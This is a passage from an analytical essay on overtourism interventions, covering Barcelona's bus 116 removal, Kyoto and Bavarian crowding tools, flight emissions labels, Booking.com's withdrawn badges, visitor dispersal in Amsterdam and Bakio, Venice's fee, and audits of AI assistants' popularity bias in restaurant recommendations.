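Barcelona's bus 116 is a neighbourhood service that runs near Park Güell, one of the city's main attractions. Tourists found the route on their phones and filled the buses. Luz López, 75, complained that even people with walking sticks couldn't get on (Euronews, 2024). The route later disappeared from Google Maps. Albert Batlle, a deputy mayor, would not confirm that the council was responsible, but Google said that it deletes a bus route only when the council asks. Catalan News' *Barcelona tackles tourist disturbances in Parc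 Güell affecting locals* states that the council had the route removed from Google Maps and other navigation apps.

According to Laia Bonet, another deputy mayor, the bus carried more than 3,000 people a day before the removal and fewer than 2,000 afterwards, sometimes fewer than 1,000. The fall of at least a third is nearly twice the 17.5% difference that Airbnb reported for its busiest destinations. A large effect is plausible because the council applied a hard filter rather than moving the bus down a list, so visitors who didn't already know about the bus couldn't choose it.

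The comparison is still weak because the city also made other changes around the park. Barcelona City Council's *New measures to improve mobility in the area around Park Güell* lists extra buses on lines serving the area, a larger restricted traffic zone and new locations for taxi ranks, including one that grew from four places to twelve. Some passengers may have switched from the 116 to a more convenient bus. Tourist numbers also vary with the season. Passenger counts from a similar bus route in another tourist district over the same weeks would help separate these causes.

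Tourists who stopped taking the bus may still have visited the park on foot, by taxi or on a different bus, and the published figures don't show whether or how they did. That matters less than usual here because residents had complained about the bus itself, so the council's passenger count closely measured the problem they wanted it to fix.

Residents' reactions come from press interviews, not a survey. César Sánchez, a local activist, told *The Guardian* that he and others had laughed at the idea but were amazed at how well it worked. The removal also took the route off residents' own apps. Long-time riders of the 116 can manage without a map, but people who have just moved to the area may not learn that the route exists.

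### Crowding information in Kyoto and Bavaria

Kyoto gives tourists more information about crowding. The city's tourism association, which acts as its destination manager, began with a trial in Arashiyama, a crowded district on the edge of the city. The association used Wi-Fi records from tourists' phones to forecast crowding and suggest more comfortable routes, according to Travel Voice's *Overcrowding in Arashiyama, Kyoto is visualized based on Wi-Fi access data*. Its current page, *Enjoy safe and secure travel in Kyoto*, shows expected crowding at the main sights by time of day on a five-point scale, with live video from some of them.

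A forecast can mislead if its data leave out some visitors. Until October 2023, the Kyoto City Tourism Association based its forecasts only on location data from Japanese visitors, who come mostly at weekends. Foreign visitors also come on weekdays, so the forecasts could show a busy Tuesday as quiet. In 2024, foreign visitors made up 10.9 million of the city's 56.1 million visitors, according to *京都府京都市*, the national tourism ministry's profile of Kyoto.

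The Kyoto road office of the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism ran a separate digital map in autumn 2024. The ministry's report on that season, *秋の観光シーズンにおける取組結果の報告*, records 191,577 page views in 45 days, or 4,257 a day. The busiest day was 22 November, when the map appeared on television. Kyoto had about 153,000 visitors on an average day that year, so there was one page view for every 36 visitors, and one person may have opened several pages. Officials nevertheless concluded that the map had become widely known. The office also examined changes in visits and traffic around the sights, but the map had so few readers that it would be hard to credit it with any change across the city.

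Growth in tourism can also hide the effect of such a service. Kyoto had 11% more visitors in 2024 than in 2023. If demand for a popular temple had grown at the same rate, and a forecast had persuaded one in ten people to avoid it, the temple would have been about as crowded as the year before. A before-and-after comparison would have shown no benefit from the forecast.

Unlike the platforms, Kyoto regularly surveys its residents about tourism. Kyoto City's *市民生活と観光の調和・両立の推進* (2026) reviews the city's measures in autumn 2025, which included spreading out visitors, collecting litter and relieving crowded buses. It reports that about 80% of residents feel bothered by crowding or bad manners. The city believes that its measures helped to some extent to balance tourism with residents' lives, but the survey cannot confirm this because it doesn't show how many residents would have been bothered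 without them. The review also reports that directing cars away from Higashiōji-dōri, a congested street, was about as effective as in the previous year, when the city had also restricted lanes.

Officials and residents may also not want the same result. *効果検証について*, a presentation on evaluating the road office's work, predicts that spreading visits more evenly will increase the total number of tourists and so help the local economy, though dispersal usually means moving a fixed number of visitors. If quieter hours and districts make room for more people, the office will meet its goal while many residents see more tourists than before.

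Bavaria has a similar service for day trips, the Ausflugsticker ("excursion ticker"). According to the state government (Bayerische Staatsregierung), users enter a destination, see how full its car parks and sights are, and find less crowded alternatives. *Ausflugsticker Bayern 2,7 Millionen Mal aufgerufen* (2021), a government press release, presents 2.7 million page views since July 2020 as proof of success. That is about 5,400 views a day for the whole state.

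The government's reply to a question in the Bayerischer Landtag (2021), the state parliament, relied on the same page views, a tourism award, good feedback from tourist boards and more than 350 active reporters. The reporters matter because a warning is useful only if it arrives before people set off. Christian Zwanziger, a Green member, later asked in the Landtag how many sites had reliable reports several times a day.

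A family that sees a full car park on the site adds one view whether it drives to another lake or goes anyway and parks on the grass, so views don't measure how many visitors the service has redirected. No public measurement of that number seems to exist. The service could produce one fairly easily, since it already collects data on how full the car parks are. It could show alternatives on randomly chosen days, hide them on the others, and compare how full the car parks were.

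Tourist information offices may be a better place for such advice than websites. Tourismus Oberbayern München's *Faktenkompass Besucherlenkung* (2026), a fact sheet on guiding visitors in Upper Bavaria, estimates that 18% to 22% of overnight guests visit one at least once. A region could test different advice at the counter in the same way, but this would miss most day visitors.

### Emissions labels in flight search

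The most common environmental intervention is a label showing each flight's emissions. Skyscanner introduced one in April 2019, and by 2022 seven flight-comparison sites had them. Travalyst, an organisation that works with large travel platforms, counted more than 130 billion searches that had displayed emissions estimates by April 2025. Skift's *Flight Emissions Data Is Everywhere* reported that Travalyst and its partners had no public data at the time on whether travellers were changing their bookings.

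Lohawala and Teng, in *Impact of Flight Emissions Information on Consumer Demand*, used US domestic bookings from 2018 to 2022 to test whether emissions labels on booking websites affect demand. The websites added labels at different times, and travellers in different states favour different websites, so exposure to labels varied by state. Cleaner flights gained most where many people used sites with labels. A flight with 10% higher emissions lost about 2.3% of its demand before labels and about 2.8% afterwards. Resources for the Future's *Information on Flight Emissions Changes How Travelers Book Flights* describes this as a 22% increase in responsiveness, which is correct but sounds larger than a shift of half a percentage point.

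The label made travellers willing to pay about $33 more per ton of CO₂ avoided. The average one-way trip emitted about half a ton, so the label would add roughly $15 to what a traveller would pay to avoid all of it. Two flights on the same route differ by much less, and if one emitted 100 kg less than the other, the increase would be $3.30.

UC Davis reports a much higher figure from experiments with hypothetical flights, where people would pay about $20 to save 100 kg, or $200 per ton. This figure is not directly comparable with the $33, which is an increase over what travellers would already have paid. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about studies in which nobody spends money. The US study is also limited because it does not observe which travellers saw a label, and its period includes the pandemic, which may have changed flying differently from state to state.

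*Effects of Emissions Labels on Consumer Choice of Lower-Emission Flights* (Shier, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in Ireland that helps to explain why the effects are small. In the experiment, 1,000 adults planned imaginary holidays in Málaga, New York and Santorini on a site that looked like Google Flights, having been told only that the study was about online shopping. One group saw no emissions data, and a second saw each flight's emissions in kilograms. A third also saw how each flight compared with the median flight on its route, such as "−19% emissions". The fourth saw all of this and, beside the cleanest flight, the number of trees that would absorb the difference.

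In a second task, participants acted as travel agents for a customer who wanted the trip with the least environmental impact. They chose among flights to Lisbon, Istanbul and Tokyo, and a correct answer improved their chances in a prize draw.

| Label | Chose the cleanest flight for their own holiday | Found the cleanest trip for the customer | Picked Tokyo for the customer | Average emissions of the customer's trip |
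|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.3% | 19% | 573 kg |
| Kilograms | 22% | 43% | 17% | 455 kg |
| Kilograms and comparison | 26% | 33% | 39% | 636 kg |
| Kilograms, comparison and trees | 28% | 42% | 37% | 573 kg |

People could use the emissions figures in kilograms when they had a reason to, but ignored them when booking for themselves. When asked to rank five considerations in choosing a flight, 69% put environmental impact last. The comparison and the trees did change some personal choices. With the trees, average emissions over the three holidays fell by 47 kg, or 3%, when the largest possible reduction was 213 kg. The UK Department for Transport's *Exploring the effect of carbon labels on consumer flight choices* (February 2026), which used simulated booking sites, also found that such comparisons made people favour cleaner flights, according to Shier and colleagues.

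When participants had to choose between destinations, however, the comparison misled them. The cleanest flight to Lisbon emitted 108 kg and the cleanest to Tokyo 533 kg, but each label compared a flight only with others on its own route. Long routes often include flights with several stops, which makes a direct flight look good by comparison. Shier and colleagues mention a direct flight from Dublin to Tokyo labelled "−43%". Only 16% of participants knew what the label compared a flight with.

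This is a serious flaw for a system that recommends destinations. The best return trip to Lisbon emits 850 kg less than the best one to Tokyo, which is 18 times what the trees saved over three holidays. A recommender that ranked trips by the percentage on the label would optimise a poor proxy and could send people further away. Ranking by kilograms is better, even though travellers tend to overlook them.

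Shier and colleagues know of only one other study of real choices, by Zhang and Ursu (2025), which used Skyscanner data from 2019. The labels increased bookings of cleaner flights only when those flights were no worse in other ways. The Vienna experiment offered a similarly easy choice between hotels. So far, information seems to work best when the options are otherwise about equal. Even a successful label does not cut emissions at once, because the dirtier plane still takes off. Resources for the Future expects a benefit only if demand shifts enough for airlines to change their aircraft or routes.

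### Why Booking.com withdrew its green leaves

The claim on a label can also be unsupported by the facts. Booking.com's "Travel Sustainable" programme rated properties' sustainability efforts from 1 to 3+ and displayed green leaves beside the properties. Skift (2024) reports that by April 2022 more than 100,000 properties had the badge, over a quarter of the hotels, motels and resorts on the site. Booking.com took the programme offline on 25 March 2024, after discussions with the Dutch consumer regulator.

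The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets objected to Booking.com's "Travel Sustainable" program because the name could suggest that travelling is itself sustainable, and because customers could not easily tell which aspects of a property the claim covered (*Booking.com takes 'Travel Sustainable' program offline following ACM action*). The regulator also thought some of the listed measures did not bring a significant benefit, according to Boutique Hotel News' *Booking.com accused over misleading sustainability ratings*. Booking.com replaced the badge with a filter for properties certified by an independent body.

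The regulator's objection was about what customers would believe, so it applies whether or not the badge changed any bookings. The number of properties with a badge does not show how many guests switched to them or how much energy or water that saved.

The new filter is based on a narrower claim that outsiders can check, but it reaches fewer people. Guests saw the leaves just by scrolling past them, while only those who already care about certificates are likely to use the filter. Comparing filter users' bookings with other guests' will therefore run into the same problem as with flexible search. Guests also can't learn much about residents from either the leaves or the filter, since a hotel with solar panels and an excellent certificate can still be on a street that is far too crowded.

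### Why a test for residents needs a different design

Platforms usually run experiments by dividing their users at random into groups. This lets them measure effects on bookings, because each booking belongs to one user, but not effects on residents, who live among visitors from both groups. If Airbnb hid flexible search from half its users, a tenant in Rome would still hear visitors from both groups, and nobody could tell from the experiment how much quieter the street would be if everyone had the tool.

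A test of the effects on residents therefore has to introduce the change in some places, or on some days, and not others. Kyoto could show its forecasts on randomly chosen days, hide them on the rest, and compare the crowds at a temple, the waits for local buses or the noise in nearby streets. Rents change too slowly for this, so a platform would have to introduce a new ranking in some towns a year or more before others.

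Such tests can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose the number of people at a temple has a standard deviation of 20% of its average from day to day, and the city shows the forecast on 60 days and hides it on 60. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$20\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{60}} = 3.7\%$$

so a difference smaller than about 7% could easily be chance. Kyoto's digital map had one page view for every 36 visitors. Even if every view had kept one person away from the temple, the crowd would have shrunk by less than 3%, too little for this test to find. By the same arithmetic, two weeks with bus 116 on the map and two weeks without it would be enough to confirm a fall of a third in its passengers.

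## Does spreading visitors out reduce harm or move it?

If a test like this showed fewer people at a temple, most of the missing visitors would have gone to places where other people live. Researchers and travel companies have long disagreed about whether that helps, because some think tourists are badly distributed and others think there are too many of them.

### Too concentrated or too many?

Ethan Lin, co-founder of the travel platform Klook, told a conference in Macau in September 2026 that overtourism is "a concentration problem, not a volume problem". *AI solves overtourism's 'concentration problem' by helping people find hidden gems* (Ang, 2026) reports that Lin expects technology to lead people to lesser-known destinations. Klook earns money when people book, so it could lose business if visitor numbers were limited and gain business if visitors were spread out.

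Majdak and de Almeida (2022), as summarised by Müllner and colleagues, agree with Lin. They propose spreading tourists across rural areas, which they argue would relieve popular destinations and bring money to places that few people visit.

The earlier example of the Square and the Riverside supports this view. Moving 400 of 1,000 tourists from the Square to the Riverside reduced the total harm to residents from 5,000 to 2,600, because harm grows faster than the number of visitors. Without the Riverside, the town would have to turn away 279 tourists to reduce harm by the same amount.

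Freya Higgins-Desbiolles (2018) argues that the tourism industry's pursuit of growth is incompatible with real sustainability, and that tourism must respect ecological and social limits (also summarised by Müllner and colleagues). In *Degrowing tourism*, Higgins-Desbiolles, Carnicelli and colleagues connect tourism with degrowth, the idea that people could thrive in an economy that doesn't depend on growth.

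The best argument for limiting visitor numbers is that some harms depend on the total, wherever visitors go. At the emission rates in Banerjee's index of city trips, a return flight to a city 600 km away produces about 144 kg of emissions per person, and a 40 km round trip by car to a quieter place adds about 4 kg. If 400 tourists made that detour, they would add 1.5 tonnes, while 400 more tourists arriving by plane would add 58 tonnes. Dispersal doesn't reduce emissions from the flights, and it may encourage more flights if it makes room for growth, as officials in Kyoto hoped it would.

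### If the Riverside is more fragile

The example assumed that visitors do the same harm in both places. Suppose the Riverside has narrow lanes and thin walls, so $n$ visitors do $n^2/50$ of harm to its residents, four times as much as at the Square. With 600 people at the Square and 400 at the Riverside, the harm is 1,800 and 3,200. The total is 5,000, the same as when everyone went to the Square, so the policy has only moved the harm. Because tourists enjoy the Riverside less, the net value falls from 5,000 to 4,200.

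The best split is now 840 and 160, with a net value of 5,640. Some dispersal still helps because the first few visitors to the Riverside do little harm. The split of 600 and 400 is better than doing nothing only if the same number of visitors does less than three times as much harm in the Riverside as in the Square.

Some quiet places are fragile, and a recommender that measured only popularity would miss this. *Sustainable Tourism in Sensitive Environments* (2018) argues that the label "sustainable tourism" has allowed development in sensitive areas, some of which were unsuitable for it.

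The first visitors may also do more harm than the formula suggests. The EU Tourism Platform's *Spreading tourists to new areas can just create new overtourism hotspots* (2026) reports an argument from the commentary site Travel Tomorrow that dispersal pushes tourists into the "backstage" areas where residents live their daily lives. Spreading visits over the year can likewise take away the quiet season. Suppose the Riverside's residents value having a place without tourists, and lose it as soon as an app starts sending people there. With the original costs, the best split is worth 6,600, 1,600 more than leaving everyone at the Square. If the residents' loss is greater than 1,600, the app should send nobody to the Riverside. Travel Tomorrow doesn't measure this loss, but a city could ask residents how much they value such places before promoting them.

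### If new visitors take the freed places

A quieter Square may attract people who used to avoid it. Suppose 400 newcomers replace the tourists who moved to the Riverside. With the original costs, residents around the Square again lose 5,000 and those along the Riverside lose 800. The total loss, 5,800, is higher than before the policy began.

Partial refilling does less damage. Residents as a whole remain better off than at the start until newcomers fill about 317 of the 400 freed places. But if the Riverside is fragile, even one newcomer leaves residents as a whole worse off than at the start.

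Refilling raises a weighted sum that counts tourists and residents equally, because the 400 newcomers gain 4,000 while the Square's residents lose 3,200. This assumes that the newcomers would otherwise have had no trip. If each could have had a trip worth more than 2 somewhere else, their real gain is smaller than the residents' loss. So the argument over total numbers is partly about whether a town should count the gains of people who haven't come yet, and better data on crowding cannot settle that.

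### What happened in Amsterdam

Amsterdam made dispersing visitors a key part of its City in Balance programme, which began in 2015. For an undergraduate thesis, *Legitimation of spatial dispersal strategies in urban tourism management in Amsterdam*, Olzheim examined policy documents and interviewed officials to find out how they justified dispersal. They mostly pointed to benefits for other districts, such as economic development. Olzheim found no evidence in their justifications that dispersal had relieved the centre.

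One difficulty was that many tourists had come to see the centre. The head of Amsterdam's marketing organisation told Skift in 2017 that half of foreign visitors were there for the first time and wanted to see the Van Gogh Museum, the canals and the Anne Frank House. He tried to promote newer districts only to returning visitors. If half of the tourists in the example insisted on the Square, the app would have to send 400 of the other 500 elsewhere to reach the best split.

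The city's statistics office has since scored each neighbourhood on tourist pressure and on liveability for residents (Mensen, Fedorova and colleagues, 2026, *Toeristische draagkracht van wijken in Amsterdam in 2025*). The pressure score uses figures such as attractions, beds and Airbnb listings, and the liveability score includes litter, drunk people in the street, nuisance from holiday lets and the supply of everyday shops. A neighbourhood counts as over capacity when pressure is high and liveability is poor. The number over capacity rose from two in 2019 to three in 2021, five in 2023 and six in 2025.

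Both parts of the Burgwallen, the area around the red-light district, were on the list every time, so the centre has not recovered. Two of the three new entries in 2025 were the Oude Pijp and Nieuwe Pijp, which are outside the central borough. The researchers had to change two of their measures of tourist pressure that year, but this probably doesn't explain the new entries, because pressure in all three was already high in 2023 and it was their liveability that became worse.

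These results don't show that dispersal caused the decline in De Pijp, because tourism also grew across the city. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief* (2026), a letter to the city council, reports that tourists' overnight stays rose from 22.9 million in 2024 to 23.7 million in 2025. That is about 2,200 more people on an average night, which could offset a fairly successful effort to move people out of the centre. Day visits fell from 24.1 million in 2019 to 21.9 million, but the letter attributes this to Dutch people coming less often, not to tourists choosing other places.

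The same measurements also partly support Lin's side. In the Museumkwartier and the Vondelparkbuurt, tourist pressure was very high but did little or no harm to liveability. A recommender could distinguish such places from De Pijp by using these neighbourhood scores, but not by using visitor counts alone.

Tourist boards and platforms often cite overnight stays as evidence that dispersal works. In Travel Weekly's *The Netherlands tourism board's Antonia Koedijk on the DMO's changing mission*, Koedijk says that North Americans now also stay overnight in The Hague and Rotterdam. They may have added those cities to a trip without spending less time in Amsterdam. Lodging visitors outside the centre also moves only part of their activity. *Airbnb in tourist cities* (2016), a study of Barcelona, cites Airbnb's finding that 74% of its properties were outside the main hotel districts. Guests did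 42% of their spending in the neighbourhoods where they stayed and the rest elsewhere.

### A village that received the visitors

Bakio, the village beside the chapel from *Game of Thrones*, suddenly received many more tourists. The case is similar to a very powerful recommendation, though no city sent them there. Batalha and Viviens argue that the series mainly redirected tourists within the Basque Country and did not greatly increase the total number.

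Bakio had 10 licensed tourist properties in 2016 and around 100 in 2025. The researchers estimate that it would have had about 22 without the series. Most of the increase came from owners converting homes into holiday lets. House prices were about 30% higher, on average, than they would otherwise have been, although most of that increase came during and after the pandemic. Owners gained, but first-time buyers had to pay more.

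Restaurant jobs rose by 44% and accommodation jobs by 188%, but the study found no change in total employment. The margin of error for that estimate is about 16% of the village's jobs in either direction, so there could still have been a useful gain or a serious loss.

The benefits did not spread far either. Other nearby municipalities gained holiday lets but had no significant increase in overnight stays or tourism jobs. Day trips to the chapel created a new concentration of visitors on the coast, although they may look like dispersal if you consider only Bilbao or San Sebastián.

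Batalha and Viviens warn that few places will ever get this much attention, and that fans of a television series may behave differently from other tourists. A recommender would usually send fewer people and could do so gradually. It could also stop recommending a place if the number of holiday-let licences began to rise, which would give an earlier warning than house prices, which took years to respond in Bakio.

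### What a fee can do that a list cannot

A recommender can influence where and when someone visits, but it cannot set the number of flights, beds or entry tickets. Even cities control only some of these. *Tourism in balance*, a case study of Amsterdam, notes that the city has limited control over international air arrivals, and the letter to the council includes a request to the Dutch government and the European Commission for more powers.

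A fee can discourage people from coming at all, but only if it is high enough. In 2024, Venice began charging day visitors €5 on 29 busy days. Tantucci (2024) reports that the city received on average 7,000 more visitors on those days than on the same days a year earlier. The fee may still have deterred some people if demand grew for other reasons, but it did not stop the increase. In 2025, the price doubled for people who booked less than four days ahead. Almost half of those charged paid the higher price, according to Euronews, so for many of them an extra €5 was not enough reason to plan earlier.

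EconoTimes' *Venice Extends Visitor-Fee Trial to 72 Days as UNESCO Questions Its Effectiveness* (2026) gives the city's provisional 2026 count of 679,553 paid entries over 60 days, a daily average 32.3% lower than in 2024. But Venice charged on more than twice as many days as in 2024, and the added days may have been quieter. If 29 of the 60 days had been as busy as the 2024 fee days, an average of about 6,300 paying visitors on the other 31 would produce the same fall. Paid entries also exclude exempt visitors.

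Venice officials said that crowding seemed to have declined on the busiest days, according to InTrieste's *Venice Day-Tripper Fee Raises More Than €5 Million* (2026). But UNESCO's World Heritage Committee described the fee's effect on visitor numbers as "not fully demonstrated". The new mayor, Simone Venturini, has proposed charging up to €50 on the busiest days. That would be a much stronger test of the fee's effect, but it would keep out people who can't afford it.

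Fees are difficult to introduce where businesses depend on free entry. Zaanse Schans, a crowded windmill village near Amsterdam, began selling a €17.50 ticket to its mills and museums in 2024. Shopkeepers thought the ticket booths misled people into believing they had to pay to enter the village, so they handed out "no ticket required" flyers (Groot Waterland, *Zaanse Schans-directeur Maarten van der Meer stapt op*, 2026). The trial ended early. The municipality then considered closing the village to the general public and charging everyone €17.50. By November 2026, opposition was so strong that the new council executive wanted a voluntary contribution instead (Drimble, *Zaanse Schans*, 2026). A voluntary contribution may raise some money, but it won't deter visitors who don't want to pay.

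A fee can also target a harmful part of a visit rather than the visit itself. In January 2025, New York began charging vehicles to enter southern Manhattan. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) reports 11% fewer vehicles in the first year and no significant change in overall visits. A tourist city whose main problem is cars could charge a similar fee while a recommender suggests trains and buses.

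The New York study also found that ignoring effects on neighbouring areas could reverse a conclusion about whether the charge harmed Manhattan's economy. Evaluations of dispersal face a similar risk. If 400 people moved from the Square to the Riverside and a researcher used the Riverside as the comparison, the Square would appear to have lost 800 visitors.

### Combining limits with recommendations

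Suppose 400 more people come to the town whenever the Square looks quieter, and anyone who can't get into the Square goes to the Riverside. With the original costs, the measures compare as follows.

| Measure | Square | Riverside | Residents' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Recommendations only | 1,000 | 400 | 5,800 |
| Limit of 600 at the Square only | 600 | 800 | 5,000 |
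| Limit of 1,000 for the whole town only | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Limit of 1,000 for the town, plus recommendations | 600 | 400 | 2,600 |

In this example, no single measure reduces the total harm to residents. A limit at the Square just sends people to the Riverside, and a limit for the whole town leaves everyone at the Square. Combining the town-wide limit with recommendations does reduce harm, because the limit keeps the freed places empty and the recommendations spread out the people who come.

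Charging visitors 6 at the Square and 4 at the Riverside, as in the earlier example, could achieve the same result without a limit. Newcomers who could have a trip worth 4 elsewhere would have no reason to come. If a recommender subtracted the charges from its scores but nobody had to pay them, the newcomers would still come.

The right total also depends on what visitors would do otherwise. If their alternatives are worth 4, the split of 600 and 400 is best. If they have no worthwhile alternative, and the town counts their gains equally with residents' losses, the best numbers are 1,000 at the Square and 800 at the Riverside. A town that gives residents' losses more weight would choose a lower total.

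A firm limit on visitor numbers makes more sense than a fee where a few extra visitors could do lasting damage, as on an eroding path. It also works when nobody knows how people will respond to a price, which has been Venice's difficulty. A fee suits places where harm grows gradually and demand changes from day to day. With either one, a recommender can suggest dates or places with spare capacity to people whose first choice is full or too expensive.

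Amsterdam already applies this combination to hotels. Since November 2024, the city has not allowed existing hotels to add beds. A developer can open a new hotel only by buying out and closing existing capacity, and the new hotel can have no more beds than it replaces. Beds can therefore move out of the centre without increasing in number. In April 2026, the city also cut the maximum for private holiday lets from 30 to 15 nights a year in nine neighbourhoods.

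These limits came late, so hotels planned before them are still opening. The city's middle forecast for 2028 is 26.5 million overnight stays, far above its ceiling of 20 million. That ceiling came from public consultation and a citizens' initiative rather than a calculation of how many visitors the city could physically hold.

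## Do AI assistants serve places better than systems trained on clicks?

The recommenders described so far learn from clicks, bookings or visits. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude learn mostly from text, and many travellers now ask them where to go. Residents don't appear in click logs, but they write to newspapers, councils and neighbourhood forums, so an assistant that draws on this text might serve places better.

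### From a question to a handful of names

An AI assistant runs on a language model, software that learns from a huge collection of text to predict what comes next. When a traveller asks where to have dinner, the assistant usually writes a few search queries, reads some of the pages they return, and combines those pages with what the model learned in training. How much it relies on each source varies. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked three assistants with web search about shopping and travel. Perplexity's Sonar always searched, GPT-5.5 searched 98% of the time, and Gemini 3.6 Flash searched only 44% of the time, otherwise answering from what it had learned in training.

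Bellogín and colleagues point out that travellers are usually new to a travel site. A system trained on clicks therefore has little data about them and recommends popular places. An assistant can start from a single sentence, such as a request for a quiet town by the sea in September. But an assistant typically names about five places and offers no second page, while a search on Airbnb can return thousands of homes.

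An assistant may also have no record of whether the traveller took its advice, in which case it cannot retrain every week on visits it caused, as the simulated restaurant apps did. A slower feedback loop probably remains, because people who follow the advice write reviews and blog posts that assistants later read. Unless someone connects the assistant to a live count of visitors, it has the same problem as the app that sent all 1,000 tourists to the Riverside.

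### Who writes what assistants read?

Text can contain information that clicks cannot, such as a neighbour's complaint about a bar. But a search for a good bar will probably return pages that recommend bars, and the complaint is more likely to be in council minutes.

In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) collected 26,993 citations from AI assistants' answers about cafés, restaurants and bars in Bali. A single beach club's website was cited most, with 5.3% of the total. Travel list and blog sites came next, including The Honeycombers (3.9%) and Wanderlog (2.2%). Tripadvisor had 2.3%, and Reddit and YouTube had 1.3% each.

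These figures fit the common claim that businesses and visitors write most of what assistants read about a place, but do not prove it. Pitenin did not sort the cited authors by where they live, and some of the 986 cited websites publish both residents and visitors. The questions were all in English, which probably made pages in Indonesian less likely to appear.

Residents write about restaurants mostly as customers, and even someone who lives above a restaurant will review its food. Training systems on text instead of clicks therefore probably adds more information about residents' tastes than about their interests as neighbours.

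Businesses have begun to edit their web pages so that assistants are more likely to use them, a practice called "generative engine optimisation". Pitenin cites an experiment in which such edits made a source up to 40% more visible, but only if the assistant had already retrieved the page. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a product page without changing its facts hardly improved its rank. Whether or not these methods work, businesses have a reason to pay for them that residents lack.

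### Bali's invisible restaurants

Most audits of assistants count how often well-known names appear, so they cannot show how many places never appear. Pitenin solved this by first listing all 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars on Google Maps in Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali.

He then wrote 96 questions from imaginary customers, including a remote worker looking for a café, a couple planning a date and a backpacker on a budget. Over seven days, he repeatedly asked these questions to four assistants with web search: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. He used the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may answer somewhat differently.

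The 2,208 answers contained 9,791 recommendations but covered only 689 venues. The other 85.6% of venues never appeared, whereas random selection would have left out only about 13%. Many of the missing venues were well established, since 72.6% of all venues with at least 50 Google ratings never appeared.

Among the venues that did appear, no small group dominated. The most recommended venue, a coffee shop in Ubud, received 1.9% of recommendations, and the top 25 together received 28.5%. The assistants also differed from one another, with any two sharing between 10 and 14 of their 20 most recommended venues.

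Pitenin separated what gets a venue into an answer from what puts it first. The table shows odds ratios, where 1.92 means the odds are 1.92 times as high for a venue with that feature. If a venue without the feature had a 0.5% chance of appearing in an answer, one with it would have a chance of nearly 1%. For reviews, mentions, ratings and coverage, the ratio compares venues that are one standard deviation apart.

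| Feature of the venue | Appearing in an answer | Coming first in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own website | 1.92 | 1.33 |
| More Google reviews | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Lists its prices | 1.54 | 1.32 |
| More mentions on the web | 1.44 | 0.92 (could be chance) |
| Higher star rating | 0.89 (could be chance) | 1.17 |
| Coverage on more review sites and blogs | 0.90 (could be chance) | 1.23 |

A venue's rating made no clear difference to whether it appeared, but the amount of information about it did. Pitenin's explanation is that an assistant must find venues in its sources before it can compare them. He calls the rating the strongest influence on the order of venues, but in his figures, the order is more strongly linked to the number of reviews.

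That number matters for popularity bias because a venue gets reviews by having customers, so an assistant with no click log can still favour places that were already busy. These are correlations, however. A well-run restaurant may have a website, many reviews and loyal customers because it is well run, so building a website might not get another restaurant into the answers.

Outdated information was a more common problem than invented information. The assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, because reviews stay online after a venue closes. Only one venue name, which appeared ten times, was probably made up.

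The study has an important conflict of interest. Norly, which funded and conducted it, sells tools for managing reviews and improving visibility in AI answers, so a finding that most restaurants are invisible and that reviews help is good for its business. Pitenin disclosed this and published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. He also reported less convenient results. The study was partly designed to test whether a Foursquare listing helps a venue, and an early analysis suggested that it did, with an odds ratio of 1.70. After he corrected errors in matching names to venues, the ratio fell to 0.84, and its difference from 1 could have been due to chance.

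The audit treats invisibility as a loss, which it often is for the owner but may not be for the neighbours. A family-run food stall that is full of regulars at lunchtime might gain little from a queue of tourists, and its regulars might lose their seats. Because each answer names only four or five venues, no exposure standard could give every venue much attention. An equal share would have been about two recommendations per venue in the whole study.

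### Are language models less biased towards popular places?

Pitenin did not test a click-trained recommender on the same venues, so his figures cannot show which kind of system spreads visitors more widely. They are also not comparable with those from the earlier restaurant simulations, which counted visits rather than recommendations.

Findings on recommenders in general are mixed. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, reports that language models without extra training in recommendation often show weaker popularity bias than older recommenders, but can also amplify it.

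Bias towards popular items may depend on how a recommender uses its language model. *EchoTrace* (2026) examined two recommenders that use a language model only to write additional material for a conventional system. Both became more biased towards popular items on all three datasets tested. In a third system, the language model made the recommendations itself, and the bias stayed the same or fell slightly. But this system also recommended items that did not exist, which can make a list look more varied without helping any real provider.

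Two audits from the second half of 2026 examined assistants directly and seem to disagree. Monaco and colleagues collected 19,200 answers to Italian questions about travel, insurance, sport, and fashion and beauty. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people search for its name on Google. The assistants cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and web search did not correct this. The real gap is probably wider, because the sample left out brands that no assistant had mentioned at least five times.

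In a second experiment, the researchers gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. That page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. A new guesthouse could face the same disadvantage just because its name is new to the model.

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, reached a more favourable conclusion about small businesses. They asked five models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, using 320 imaginary customers who differed in age, income, sex and whether they were locals or tourists. When they simulated many people following the advice, visits and spending moved away from chains and fast food towards independent restaurants with table service.

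Both results can be true, because "popular" means something different in each. A burger chain may have more customers than any other restaurant in a neighbourhood, yet few people would recommend it to a visitor. A model trained on visits will favour the chain, while one trained on text will favour the places people write about. Switching from visits to text therefore helps independent restaurants that critics like, but not those that nobody writes about.

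On average, 94.2% of the restaurants in a neighbourhood never appeared in a model's answers, whichever customer was asking. Newer models did only slightly better. This share was 97.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 91.1% for the much more recent GPT-6 Luna. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search did not help, and in three of the five cities it left out even more restaurants.

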